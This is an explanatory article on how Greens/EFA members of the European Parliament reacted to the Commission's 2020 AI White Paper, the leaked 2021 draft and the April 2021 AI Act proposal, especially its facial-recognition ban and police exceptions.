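# How the Greens/EFA group responded to the European Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021

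## What did the Commission plan in 2020, and how did Greens/EFA members react?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, fourteen months after publishing a policy paper that set out options for such a law. The Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA), a political group in the European Parliament, had wanted binding rules on AI and welcomed them. But its members objected that the proposed ban on biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other bodily features) was too narrow and had too many exceptions for the police, and that most companies selling risky AI systems would check their own compliance. Some of these criticisms date from February 2020, before the Commission had drafted a law.

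### The group and its part in EU law-making

The Greens/EFA group combines Green parties with the regionalist parties of the European Free Alliance, from places such as Catalonia and Corsica. Pirate Party members had sat with the Greens since first winning seats in 2009, and the group included four between 2019 and 2024, three Czech and one German. The Pirate movement grew out of campaigns against strict copyright law and online surveillance. The four Pirates could not form their own group because the Parliament's rules in 2019 required at least 25 members from at least seven countries. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) outside any group have little say over who handles which law.

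Several of the group's MEPs spoke on AI. Kim van Sparrentak (a Dutch Green), Alexandra Geese (a German Green) and Marcel Kolaja (a Czech Pirate) sat on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, which Petra De Sutter, a Belgian Green, chaired. Kolaja coordinated the group's work there. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate, worked on civil liberties and later negotiated for the group on a parliamentary report about AI in policing and the courts.

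These MEPs' options depended on the stage a law had reached. In the EU only the Commission can normally propose legislation. It sends a proposal to the Parliament and to the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. In the Parliament a committee appoints one MEP as rapporteur to draft amendments, and the other groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate over them. The full Parliament then votes on its position, and its negotiators bargain with the Council until both can adopt the same text. Before there is a proposal, as in February 2020, MEPs can only pass non-binding resolutions, formally ask the Commission to legislate, and talk to the press.

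### The White Paper

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. A white paper presents policy options for comment and has no legal force. On legislation, the Commission concluded only that a new law on AI "may be needed".

The Commission wanted the obligations in any new law to fall on high-risk AI systems, which companies could sell and use only if they met certain requirements. A system would count as high-risk if it operated in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and was also used there in a way likely to cause significant risk. The Commission gave the example of software that schedules hospital appointments. Healthcare might well be on the list of sectors, but a fault in that software would not normally endanger anyone enough to justify a law.

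AI would count as high-risk in any sector when used in recruitment and in decisions affecting workers' rights, or for remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". The Commission used "remote biometric identification" to mean establishing who several people are, at a distance, in a public space and on a continuing basis, by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. This differs from an airport passport gate, which compares one traveller's face with one stored image to confirm that the traveller is the passport's holder.

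For high-risk systems, the European Commission listed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. It also wanted an "objective, prior conformity assessment". This check would take place before a system reached the market and could include testing the algorithms and inspecting the data used to develop them. Member states could entrust the checks to notified bodies, which are independent organisations they authorise to carry them out. The Commission argued that independent assessment would increase trust, but it did not commit to using notified bodies in every case. The White Paper divided duties between "developers" and "deployers" of AI. The later law instead uses the term "provider" for the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

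This scheme had no category of forbidden AI. On facial recognition, the Commission restated existing data protection law, which allowed remote biometric identification only where it was justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. It also promised a "broad European debate" about whether anything could justify using the technology in public places, and what safeguards should then apply. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, had sounded stricter a few days earlier. The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020) reports her view that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already prohibited the technology because its users could not obtain consent. But the White Paper pointed to another legal ground, substantial public interest, and a government that wants cameras in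 railway stations will usually invoke a ground of that kind.

### The ban that dropped out

An earlier draft from December 2019, which several news organisations obtained in January 2020, had gone further by raising the possibility of a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces. MIT Technology Review reported that the ban would last five years, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported two to three. But *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, by the journalist Samuel Stolton, quotes the draft itself, under which public and private actors would have had to stop using the technology "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)" while experts worked out how to assess its effects.

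According to Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology*, the draft would have allowed exceptions to the ban for security projects and research. Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, reported that the officials who wrote the draft did not include the ban among their three recommended options because it "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". They preferred to concentrate on applying the GDPR. By 21 January, a new version of the paper no longer mentioned a ban, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*.

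Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, suggested to MIT Technology Review that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the officials argued against the ban in the same document that raised it. The Commission probably considered a ban and leaned against it, rather than planning one and then retreating.

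Another change, to the definition of high-risk systems, drew less attention. According to Stolton, the leaked draft counted a system as high-risk if it met either of two criteria, one about its sector and one about the harm it could do. The final White Paper required both, so a dangerous use in an unlisted sector would have been exempt from the requirements unless it was a special case such as recruitment.

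### Two statements on one day

Greens/EFA responded on the day of publication with the press release *A boost for innovation and anti-discrimination* (2020), which consists of comments by van Sparrentak and Kolaja. The release covered the Commission's whole digital package, which also included a data strategy.

Van Sparrentak called the digital strategy "a step in the right direction" and welcomed its separation of low-risk from high-risk AI, expecting this to leave companies free to use harmless systems for public benefit, for example in medicine or climate protection. Van Sparrentak also credited the Commission with "setting new standards" against discrimination by screening high-risk systems before anyone used them to grant loans, select job applicants or sell insurance. This reading was generous, because the Commission had said only that recruitment, of those three uses, would always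 be high-risk. Lending and insurance systems would have counted as high-risk only if they met the two-part test, and the Commission named neither finance nor insurance among its example sectors.

Van Sparrentak's one criticism was that supervision by national authorities would be "problematic", because only supervision at European level could deal adequately with global suppliers. The European Commission had indeed proposed a framework in which national authorities would cooperate, exchange information and receive guidance, with help from a committee of experts. It had not proposed a European regulator with its own powers over AI companies.

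Kolaja's comment mostly dealt with surveillance, though it also discussed supporting European IT companies and letting Facebook users switch to another service without losing their contacts. Kolaja wanted the Commission to "urgently introduce a moratorium on mass surveillance through facial recognition and behavioural control", and accused it of "paving the way" for such surveillance instead. Kolaja cited constant monitoring, mass false reports and systematic discrimination as reasons for the moratorium.

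The accusation makes sense because classifying remote biometric identification as high-risk allows companies to sell it and authorities to use it once they meet the requirements, provided data protection law also allows it. That is the desired result in van Sparrentak's example of a loan application, where the aim is a fairer system that people keep using. But Kolaja objected to the use itself, and testing would not answer that objection. More accurate cameras would reduce the false reports but would still track everyone who walked past.

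The false reports arise partly because the systems scan so many people. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a system that wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand would produce about a hundred false alarms daily. If very few wanted people pass through, nearly all its alarms would be false. In early 2020, Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, according to Stolton, and France was preparing a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance.

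The two MEPs did not contradict each other, since van Sparrentak did not mention facial recognition and Kolaja did not mention the risk categories. A year later, the group roughly combined their positions, welcoming a system of risk tiers but wanting some uses kept out of it. Still, the two halves of the press release, read separately, would have given quite different ideas of what Greens/EFA thought of the Commission's plans. The Pirates' history of campaigning against surveillance probably explains some of the difference.

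### The resolution of 12 February

A week before the White Paper, the Parliament had adopted a resolution on automated decision-making, meaning decisions about people that software makes or prepares. The group had a large part in it. Its press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), names Geese as the initiator and De Sutter as rapporteur. The text had passed in committee by 39 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to Finextra's *European MEPs demand strong set of consumer rights in AI roll out*.

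Geese called it a "huge success" that the group had won a majority for "strong rights against discrimination", with gender and origin as the main concerns. The resolution's wording is milder. The version that the committee put to the vote, De Sutter's *Motion for a resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020), called for high-quality, unbiased data and explainable, unbiased algorithms. It said consumers should be able to have a human review a final automated decision and to obtain redress. It also urged the Commission to watch for automated discrimination by nationality or place of residence, but did not mention gender. According to Parltrack's *Resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020), the adopted text kept the points about unbiased data and human review. The resolution was not binding, so it created no rights that a rejected loan applicant could use in court.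 It was useful to the group because it gave the Commission instructions, backed by a broad majority, a week before the Commission announced its plans.

De Sutter said that the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the centre-right European People's Party had blocked the inclusion of sustainability and climate goals. The motion indeed contains nothing on climate. She still asked the Commission to assess AI's environmental impact and energy consumption. The Commission was somewhat more receptive than the Parliament. It wrote in the White Paper that the environmental impact of AI systems "needs to be duly considered throughout their lifecycle", including the resources used for training and data storage, but did not put this among the requirements for high-risk systems.

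Three days after the vote, Kolaja (2020) returned to the resolution in *Automated decision making*, arguing that consumers should not have to prove that a complex system had harmed them. Providers should have to show that it worked properly and did not discriminate. Developers should document their software and data, but authorities should at least have the power to audit, since "we cannot rely only on the information the companies provide us with". Kolaja would have preferred free and open-source software, which researchers and civil society could inspect. These views were compatible with the White Paper, in which the Commission wanted authorities to have access to documentation and spoke well of independent assessment. They conflicted with the April 2021 proposal, which let most providers of high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves.

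### The argument over a moratorium

Like Kolaja, Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties organisations, wanted a pause. On the day the White Paper appeared, he urged the EU to prevent the deployment of mass surveillance technologies whose effects it did not fully understand, as Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reports. In *Stop biometric mass surveillance now!*, the MEP Patrick Breyer backed a call by 44 civil society organisations for a ban, and objected to software that reports "unusual behaviour" as well as to facial recognition. He then used parliamentary amendments to request that the Commission propose a ban on AI for mass surveillance, and on any use of biometric technology by private actors in public spaces, as Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows.

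Support from inside the EU's institutions carried more weight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, gave its opinion on the White Paper on 29 June. It backed a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces, covering faces, gait, voice, keystrokes and other behavioural signals (EDPS, 2020). It wanted the moratorium to last until the EU and its member states had safeguards in place and had held a democratic debate. This was close to Kolaja's demand and far wider than the ban in the December draft. The EDPS also wanted a "more robust and nuanced" risk classification than the one van Sparrentak had welcomed.

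The public consultation on the White Paper had closed two weeks earlier, on 14 June, according to Stolton. The original deadline was 19 May. A ban on facial recognition in public places had the support of 28% of respondents. Kilian Gross, a Commission official working on the file, responded that "we will not exclude any option", according to IAPP's *European Commission won't rule out potential ban on facial recognition technology*.

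## What did they object to in the draft leaked in April 2021?

The Greens/EFA members who wanted bans had found allies in other groups before anyone outside the Commission had seen a draft. On 8 March 2021, 116 MEPs wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to ask for "the possibility to ban or prohibit" uses of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights, as Wahl reports in *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* (2021). Geese and Kolaja led the letter with the Social Democrats Brando Benifei and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, and Kateřina Konečná of the Left group, according to *116 MEPs agree* (2021), a post by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi).

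The MEPs also wanted mandatory rules for some uses outside the high-risk category, according to Digital Watch's *MEPs call on the European Commission to prioritise human rights*. In the White Paper, the Commission had planned new binding obligations only for high-risk systems.

The MEPs asked for the "possibility" of bans, a modest request that probably helped attract 116 signatures. EDRi and 61 other organisations had called for more specific prohibitions, including on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that infers people's sensitive characteristics. The MEPs supported that appeal in general terms.

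In her answer of 29 March, von der Leyen promised mandatory rules for all high-risk systems and "even stronger measures" for applications incompatible with fundamental rights, according to the summary in EDRi's *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021). "Stronger measures" could mean bans or stricter conditions, and the draft leaked two weeks later contained both.

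### What the draft would have banned

The press reported the leak on 13 April. The draft dated from January, and the French law blog hervecausse.info published the text in *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021). Square brackets and the word "optional" mark many passages that officials had not yet settled.

Unlike the White Paper, the draft had a category of forbidden AI. Article 4(1) prohibited four practices:

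- manipulating people, through the design of an interface, into acting or forming opinions to their own detriment
- using information about people to exploit their vulnerabilities
- indiscriminate surveillance
- general-purpose social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour in many settings and then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did

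The surveillance ban applied to systems used "in a generalised manner to all natural persons without differentiation". The draft's examples were large-scale tracking of people through their communications, location or other personal data, whether collected online or in physical places.

Article 4(2) then exempted the first three practices, but not social scoring, when they served to safeguard public security. The exemption applied only if a law authorised the practice, public authorities or someone acting for them carried it out, and there were safeguards that complied with EU law. The words about public authorities were in brackets. Without them, private companies could have used the exemption on their own behalf if a law authorised them to.

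Articles 42 and 43 allowed remote biometric identification in public places with prior authorisation. A police force that wanted to scan faces in a station would have had to submit a data protection impact assessment, including evidence of the system's accuracy and its effects on different groups. The data protection authority would then have published a summary of the plan for at least 15 working days of public comment, informed two European boards of its draft decision, and approved or refused the plan.

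The draft also listed optional limits on such uses. Officials considered restricting them to serious crime and terrorism, to six hours a day and to 30% of a local area, with exceptions in a state of emergency. If the Commission had dropped these limits, a shop as well as the police could in principle have applied for authorisation, subject to data protection law.

The draft's exceptions got most of the attention in Brussels, but some outside readers emphasised its restrictions. *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses*, from the American privacy organisation EPIC, described "strict limits on mass surveillance" while noting the exceptions.

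### The letter of 15 April

Two days after the leak, 40 MEPs wrote to the Commission, with Breyer as the first signatory. About 21 were from Greens/EFA, including Geese, van Sparrentak and all four Pirates. The others came from the liberal Renew group, the Social Democrats, the Left and the far-right Identity and Democracy group, and a couple belonged to no group. Nobody from the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, signed. The letter had support from left and right, but it did not show that most MEPs supported a ban.

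The signatories welcomed the principle of Article 4(1) but objected to its wording on surveillance. They wrote that no system could affect "all natural persons", since the world has eight billion people. They wanted the ban to cover all untargeted mass surveillance, however many people a system monitored.

A court would probably not have read the phrase so literally, because the ban would then have applied to nothing. But the draft did not say how much surveillance would trigger the ban. A city that scanned every face in its stations could have argued that it was watching only passengers, not everyone. Articles 42 and 43 would have supported the city's case, since they set conditions for face scanning in public places, which would have had little point if Article 4 already prohibited it. The MEPs' request for clearer wording was therefore reasonable, even though their reference to eight billion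 people was rhetorical.

They objected mainly to the security exemption, which they wanted the Commission to delete. CADE's *Members of European Parliament and civil society groups call on Commission* quotes them as writing, "Public security is precisely what mass surveillance is being justified with". They cited the Data Retention Directive, an EU law that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2014.

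For public authorities acting in the name of security, the ban in Article 4 would have added almost nothing. To use the exemption, a government would have needed a law and safeguards. Judges could have struck down that law, as they had struck down data retention, but they could already have done so under existing fundamental rights. The ban would mainly have restrained companies acting for their own purposes and authorities acting for purposes other than security.

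Kolaja made a similar argument in *Leaked Commission's plan on artificial intelligence* (2021), published on his website, kolaja.eu. He wrote that authorities could use the exemption to monitor people's location, private communications and social media activity. He was most worried about countries where the courts are not independent, and accused the Hungarian government of having persecuted journalists in the name of national security. A lack of independent courts weakens the argument that judges would enforce the safeguards, because a person under surveillance would normally have to bring a case in a national court first.

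In a separate open letter, EDRi (2021) and 14 of its member organisations also asked the Commission to remove the broad exceptions. The MEPs and these organisations did not assess the draft independently. Breyer and Kolaja were listed supporters of Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric surveillance in which EDRi took part, and the MEPs used many of the same arguments as the organisations.

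### Could the draft have legalised facial recognition?

The 40 MEPs objected more strongly to Articles 42 and 43, which in their view failed to ban biometric mass surveillance and might even make it lawful where it was then illegal. Patrick Breyer's *MEPs call on European Commission to ban mass surveillance* repeats the warning that the articles could "create a new legal basis" for it.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. One exception covers processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest and has a basis in EU or national law. An EU regulation that said when remote biometric identification "shall be allowed" might look like such a law. The rules for the police are mostly in a separate directive on data protection in law enforcement, which raises the same problem because it also allows EU law to authorise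 the use of biometric data.

The draft gives some grounds for doubting this reading. In Article 8, on training data, the drafters stated explicitly that checking high-risk systems for bias would count as a substantial public interest under Article 9 of the GDPR. They knew how to create a legal basis, but they included no similar statement in Article 42. They also required a data protection impact assessment before any authorisation, and repeated in the preamble that processing biometric data is prohibited in principle.

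The condition that EU or national law must authorise the use was optional. Without it, a police force could have argued that it needed only approval under Article 43. The MEPs asked for a sentence making clear that the new rules applied in addition to data protection law, which would have settled the matter. Von der Leyen (2021) later told Breyer that the Commission did not intend to weaken existing law and that the leak did not reflect its final position. The official proposal of 21 April did ban some police use of the technology, but the leaked text was already three months old, so the letters may have had little to do with the ban.

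### Gender, ethnicity and other traits

The signatories also wanted to prohibit software that recognises sensitive characteristics such as gender, sexuality, ethnicity, health and disability. This differs from identification because software can infer the ethnicity of everyone entering a shop, for example, without establishing who they are.

The draft required only that people be told when such a system was processing their data, unless the use was high-risk, in which case further requirements applied. Notice would have done little for people in a station or a government office, where those who object often cannot go elsewhere.

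The MEPs argued that these systems force people into crude categories and can feed discriminatory policing. Geese went further, telling the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that anyone who reduces people to their looks discriminates against them, and that a machine doing the same is no better. She thought the benefits, if any, were so small that Europe should reject the technology by law. On this view, making the software more accurate would not solve the problem. Software that correctly identifies gay people would be more dangerous to them in the hands of a hostile government than software that guesses at random.

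But the letter's wording was too broad. It called for a ban on automated recognition of health status and disability, without limiting the ban to surveillance. Taken literally, this would cover a program that finds signs of disease in a patient's scan, though van Sparrentak had hoped to see more AI in fields including medicine. The signatories presumably meant cameras in public places and profiling. A workable ban would have had to be limited to those uses or exempt medical use.

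### The letter of 16 April

A day later, 35 MEPs sent a second letter, which focused on discrimination. According to CADE, they argued that the draft failed to prohibit uses of AI that would be especially harmful to historically marginalised and oppressed minorities. They wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public places without exception. Geese probably drafted this letter, since the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported on the same day that she had written one with 33 co-signatories, though that count is slightly lower.

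The 35 also asked for a ban or moratorium on automated technologies in border and migration control until independent experts had assessed whether they met international human rights standards. The draft classed AI for asylum and visa applications as high-risk, which would have let authorities use it once it met the requirements. The preamble gave a good reason for more caution, which was that people in these situations are particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities, and some of the harm may be irreversible. For example, someone wrongly deported to a dangerous country may never get the chance to appeal.

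In total, 61 MEPs signed at least one of the two letters, according to Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), so 14 signed both. The 61 were little more than half of the 116 who had signed in March. Some of the difference may be because there were only two or three days to collect names, but a specific ban was also harder to support than the possibility of one.

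On his website, Kolaja made a further point about discrimination. He complained that the draft divided AI into high-risk systems and everything else, leaving out the automated filters that platforms use to remove posts. He argued that these filters often misjudge context and so suppress posts by vulnerable groups. His description was incomplete, because the draft also prohibited some practices and set transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, but he was right that content filters were not on the high-risk list. He repeated his call for open code and wanted third parties to check high-risk systems.

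### Did a majority of citizens want a ban?

In the letter of 15 April, the signatories ended their case against biometric mass surveillance by claiming that a ban "is what a majority of citizens want", but they cited no survey. They may have been relying on a poll that YouGov conducted in ten EU countries in March 2021, which Breyer publicised five days after the letter in *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission* (2021).

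In that poll, 55% of respondents who took a position opposed facial recognition in public spaces. Among those aged 18 to 34, the figure was 61%. Neither Breyer's press release nor Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), which repeats the numbers, includes the exact question, identifies who commissioned the poll or reports how many people were undecided.

The result is so close that the share of undecided respondents matters. If 20% were undecided, only 44% of all respondents were opposed and 36% were in favour. Opponents were a majority of all respondents only if fewer than about 9% were undecided, which would be low for a question about an unfamiliar technology. The poll supports the claim that more people opposed facial recognition in public than favoured it, at least in those ten countries.

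The poll result is weaker evidence for the claim about a ban. Someone may dislike facial recognition in public and still accept it for finding a kidnapped child, and answers may depend on whether the question mentions shops, the police or neither. Greens/EFA further obscured this distinction by describing the result as opposition to "biometric mass surveillance", a term that already implies disapproval.

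Other evidence from the time suggests general unease. The Irish Times' *Contact-tracing apps pose many privacy challenges* reported an EU survey in which fewer than one in five people were willing to share an image of their face with public administrations, and only 6% with a private company. But people unwilling to share their own image might still accept the police using cameras to look for someone else.

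The Commission was also careless with its own figures. In the leaked draft, it wrote that a "large majority" of respondents to the White Paper consultation favoured a ban, new guidelines or legislation, or other limits. This majority combined people who wanted to prohibit the technology with people who wanted to allow it under rules. Only 28% had asked for a ban in public places, and because anyone could respond to the consultation, that figure is weak evidence of what the general public wanted.

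### How many innocent people would the cameras report?

The MEPs also wrote that critics blamed the technology for wrongly reporting "large numbers of innocent citizens". In his release about the poll, Breyer said that scientists warned of innocent people falling under suspicion "in up to 99% of cases". Because wanted people are rare, 99% of the people a system flags can be innocent even if it misidentifies far fewer than 99% of the faces it scans.

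Take again a station with 100,000 passengers a day, and suppose that five of them are on a police watchlist and that the system recognises four of the five. These are invented numbers, not results from a police trial. The outcome then depends on how often the system mistakes an ordinary passenger for someone on the list:

| Passengers wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Correct alarms per day | Share of alarms that are false |
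|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

If the system in the first row recognised only one wanted person that day instead of four, about 99% of its alarms would be false, even though it raises no alarm for 99.9% of ordinary passengers. Breyer's figure is therefore plausible for a busy place and a short watchlist, but it is the share of alarms that are false, not the share of passengers wrongly flagged. It would also fall quickly with better software.

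An officer can compare the two pictures and dismiss a false alarm without making an arrest, and the passenger may never know. But checking a hundred alarms a day takes time, and officers used to false alarms may miss a real one. Some passengers will have to stop and show identification because they resemble a stranger.

The people wrongly flagged may also come from the same groups each time. The draft's preamble acknowledged that technical inaccuracies could have discriminatory effects, particularly by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. If a minority made up 10% of passengers and the system wrongly flagged its members five times as often as others, they would receive more than a third of the false alarms. Under Article 42, the police would have had to submit evidence about such differences before using the system. But the draft set no maximum error rate, so each data protection authority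 would have had to decide how many false alarms were acceptable, both overall and for each group.

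## Why did they call the ban on biometric identification too narrow and its police exceptions too wide?

Article 5 of the proposal that the Commission published on 21 April 2021 banned remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, when used for law enforcement in real time in publicly accessible spaces. Greens/EFA members objected that the ban did not cover recorded footage or private companies, and that its exceptions would let the police use the technology anyway.

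### What Article 5 prohibited

The Commission's proposal counted identification as real-time if the system captured a face, compared it with a database and identified the person "without a significant delay" (European Parliament, 2024). Short delays still counted as real time, so the police could not escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. But the Commission did not say how long a significant delay was. The proposal defined a publicly accessible space as any physical place open to the public, even one that required a ticket, which excluded websites.

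The ban applied only to the use of biometric identification systems, so companies could go on selling real-time facial recognition as a high-risk product. For social scoring by public authorities, the Commission proposed to prohibit both the sale and the use of the software.

The police could still use it where this was "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
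- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrator or suspect of one of 32 listed offences, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned

The Commission took the list and the three-year threshold from the law on the European arrest warrant, under which EU countries hand over suspects to one another. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a compilation for a workshop that the law professor Theodore Christakis organised, shows that the list runs from terrorism, murder and rape to fraud, corruption, forgery of documents and product piracy. In the preamble, the Commission acknowledged that the police would need live identification "to highly varying degrees" for these offences, but it kept them all.

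The threshold refers to the maximum sentence a court may impose. A first-time fraudster who could expect a suspended sentence would still meet it if the law allowed three years in prison.

For each use, the police needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which had to be satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use was necessary and proportionate. It had to consider how much harm was likely without the system and how the system would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the people covered. In an urgent case, the police could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use, and Article 5 set no deadline for the request.

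Police could use real-time identification for any of the three purposes only if their member state passed a law allowing it. A state could also allow it only for finding missing children.

### What had changed since the leak

The Commission dropped the leaked draft's ban on indiscriminate surveillance and its system of approval by data protection authorities. The official text was stricter on the police in most respects, because it replaced the vague exemption for public security with a list of purposes. But the police no longer had to submit their plans for public comment.

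The official text was looser for companies than the leaked draft. A shop that wanted to identify its customers would have needed approval under the draft but none under the proposed AI Act.

The Commission did meet one request from the letter of 15 April, whose signatories feared that the new rules would make existing surveillance lawful. It wrote in the preamble that the regulation was not intended to give the police a legal basis for processing personal data, and that other uses of biometric identification still had to comply with data protection law.

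### A robber, a pickpocket and a shop

Suppose the police are looking for a man suspected of armed robbery and expect him to pass through a city's main station today. The ban covers comparing every passenger's face with his photograph as they walk by. But armed robbery is on the list, so the police may go ahead if national law provides for it, the offence carries a long enough sentence and a judge agrees. They may not do the same to find a pickpocket, because ordinary theft is not on the list. Any authorised search would also scan everyone else in the station.

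If the police search the station's recordings the next day, the ban does not apply, since a day is presumably a significant delay. They need no authorisation under Article 5 and can look for the pickpocket as well as the robber. The software would still be high-risk and have to meet requirements such as logging and human oversight. The data protection directive for law enforcement would also apply, and it allows the police to use biometric data only where strictly necessary. Whether a judge has to approve the search depends on national law.

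The AI Act's proposed ban on real-time biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces would not have stopped a shop from comparing customers' faces with pictures of past shoplifters. The Commission listed shops as an example of such spaces, but the ban covered only law enforcement, and a shop acting for itself is not a law enforcement authority. The GDPR's ban on biometric identification does apply, and a shop can hardly avoid it by getting explicit consent from everyone who walks in. The shop's cameras may well be illegal under the GDPR, but the AI Act would have added nothing to that prohibition.

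### The reactions of 21 April

On the day the proposal was published, Greens/EFA welcomed clear rules on AI but criticised the Commission for continuing to allow automatic facial recognition in public spaces. Van Sparrentak called the proposal "an essential first step towards global standards" that "lacks bite in crucial places". She approved of its attention to the risks of AI for democracy, the environment and the climate. She also wanted bans on manipulation by social media platforms and on surveillance of workers, certification of all high-risk systems, and a way for people to complain to the authorities. She warned that without strong enforcement, large platforms would get a "free pass", as she thought they did under the GDPR.

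In the same press release, Breyer called the conditions for police use "a mere smokescreen" and said the proposal would bring facial recognition in public spaces "to the entire European Union". The second claim was wrong, since the text left each member state to decide whether to allow it. "Smokescreen" was also too strong for countries with independent courts, where a judge could refuse a request. It was fairer as a warning about countries where judges approve whatever the police ask for, which had been Kolaja's main worry about the leaked draft.

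The four Pirates in the group issued their own statement, Patrick Breyer's *Commission’s proposal for regulation on AI opens door for biometric mass surveillance*. They welcomed rules for new technologies but argued that the proposal "creates a legal basis" for member states to introduce biometric mass surveillance on a broad scale. Kolaja complained of "wide exemptions" that governments could easily exploit.

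The argument about a legal basis was weaker than it had been a week earlier. The preamble contained a disclaimer, and Article 5 would have overridden the more general rule on biometric data in the police directive. Under that rule, governments could authorise live facial recognition for any police purpose if it was strictly necessary, whereas the proposal would have legally limited them to the three purposes in Article 5. The Pirates may still have been right about the politics, because a government that wanted the cameras could now present its law as following a European model.

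The Pirates did not oppose AI in general. In the same statement, Markéta Gregorová said that governments, militaries and businesses had "no choice but to advance" on AI, and Mikuláš Peksa wanted non-personal data collected with taxpayers' money to be open to everyone for training AI systems. The Pirates also disclosed there that they had commissioned the YouGov poll on facial recognition, which is another reason to check the exact question.

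Geese criticised the exceptions in an interview for The Verge's *EU outlines wide-ranging AI regulation*. "There are just too many exceptions and they are quite arbitrary," she said, adding that she saw no point in rejecting biometric recognition and then "granting continuous exceptions". There were only three exceptions, but one of them covered 32 offences. "Arbitrary" is a fair description of that list, because it came from the arrest warrant law, where its purpose was to speed up the transfer of suspects between countries, not to decide when the police may scan a crowd. Maximum sentences also differ between countries, so the same crime could justify live facial recognition in one country but not in another.

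Geese also suspected that the member states' interior ministers had forced the Commission to weaken an earlier ban. She presented this as an impression ("It looks like"), and the leaked draft only partly supports it. The draft's ban on indiscriminate surveillance was dropped from the official text, but it had a security exemption, so it gave interior ministers less reason to object than the official text did. If the ministers did intervene, they may have done so before the leaked draft was written.

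Her overall view of the proposal was much like van Sparrentak's. She told The Verge that she was "a little bit suspicious" but very happy that the EU was trying to set a global standard.

### The Commission's defence

European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021) describes a heated debate between supporters of a total ban, including the Greens, and people who thought the technology had "a lot to offer as a tool for enhancing public security" under strict safeguards. Von der Leyen defended the safeguards in her 10 May reply to the letter of 15 April.

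Von der Leyen agreed that mass surveillance technologies could have a chilling effect on democracy, and that unconditional use of remote biometric identification might make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating. But she thought the technology could also help visually impaired people, find missing children and stop a specific and imminent terrorist attack. She therefore defended the exceptions as "few" and "narrowly defined", pointing to the limits in time and space, the authorisation by a judge or independent authority and the need for national law.

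She also wrote that providers would have to use high-quality data and test for accuracy and discrimination, and that two people would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it, a rule she called "4-eyes" control. She added that a third party would assess all remote biometric identification systems. This was not quite accurate, because the proposal let a provider assess its own system if it had fully applied official technical standards.

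The Commission's best example of a justified police exception is the search for a missing child. If a kidnapper is likely to take a child through one of three stations in the next few hours, searching the recordings tomorrow may be too late, and few parents would accept other passengers' privacy as a reason not to look. The complete ban the MEPs wanted would have prevented police from using live facial recognition in this case. In their statements of 21 April, Breyer and Geese did not explain why the ban was worth losing that option.

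Von der Leyen's other examples help her case less. Helping visually impaired people is not law enforcement, so Article 5 would not have banned it even without the exceptions. That example is an argument against banning all recognition in public places, but not for letting the police use it. She wrote that the exception for suspects covered "serious crimes exhaustively enumerated" in the arrest warrant law, but that list included product piracy. She could have defended the exceptions for missing children and imminent attacks without defending the one for suspects. The exception for suspects would probably have accounted for most police requests, since fraud and drug trafficking are far more common than kidnappings and terrorist plots.

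### The data protection authorities' opinion

On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS sided with the critics in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features, such as faces, gait and voice, in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". They also wanted to ban systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, as the MEPs had requested in April. A year earlier, the EDPS had asked only for a moratorium.

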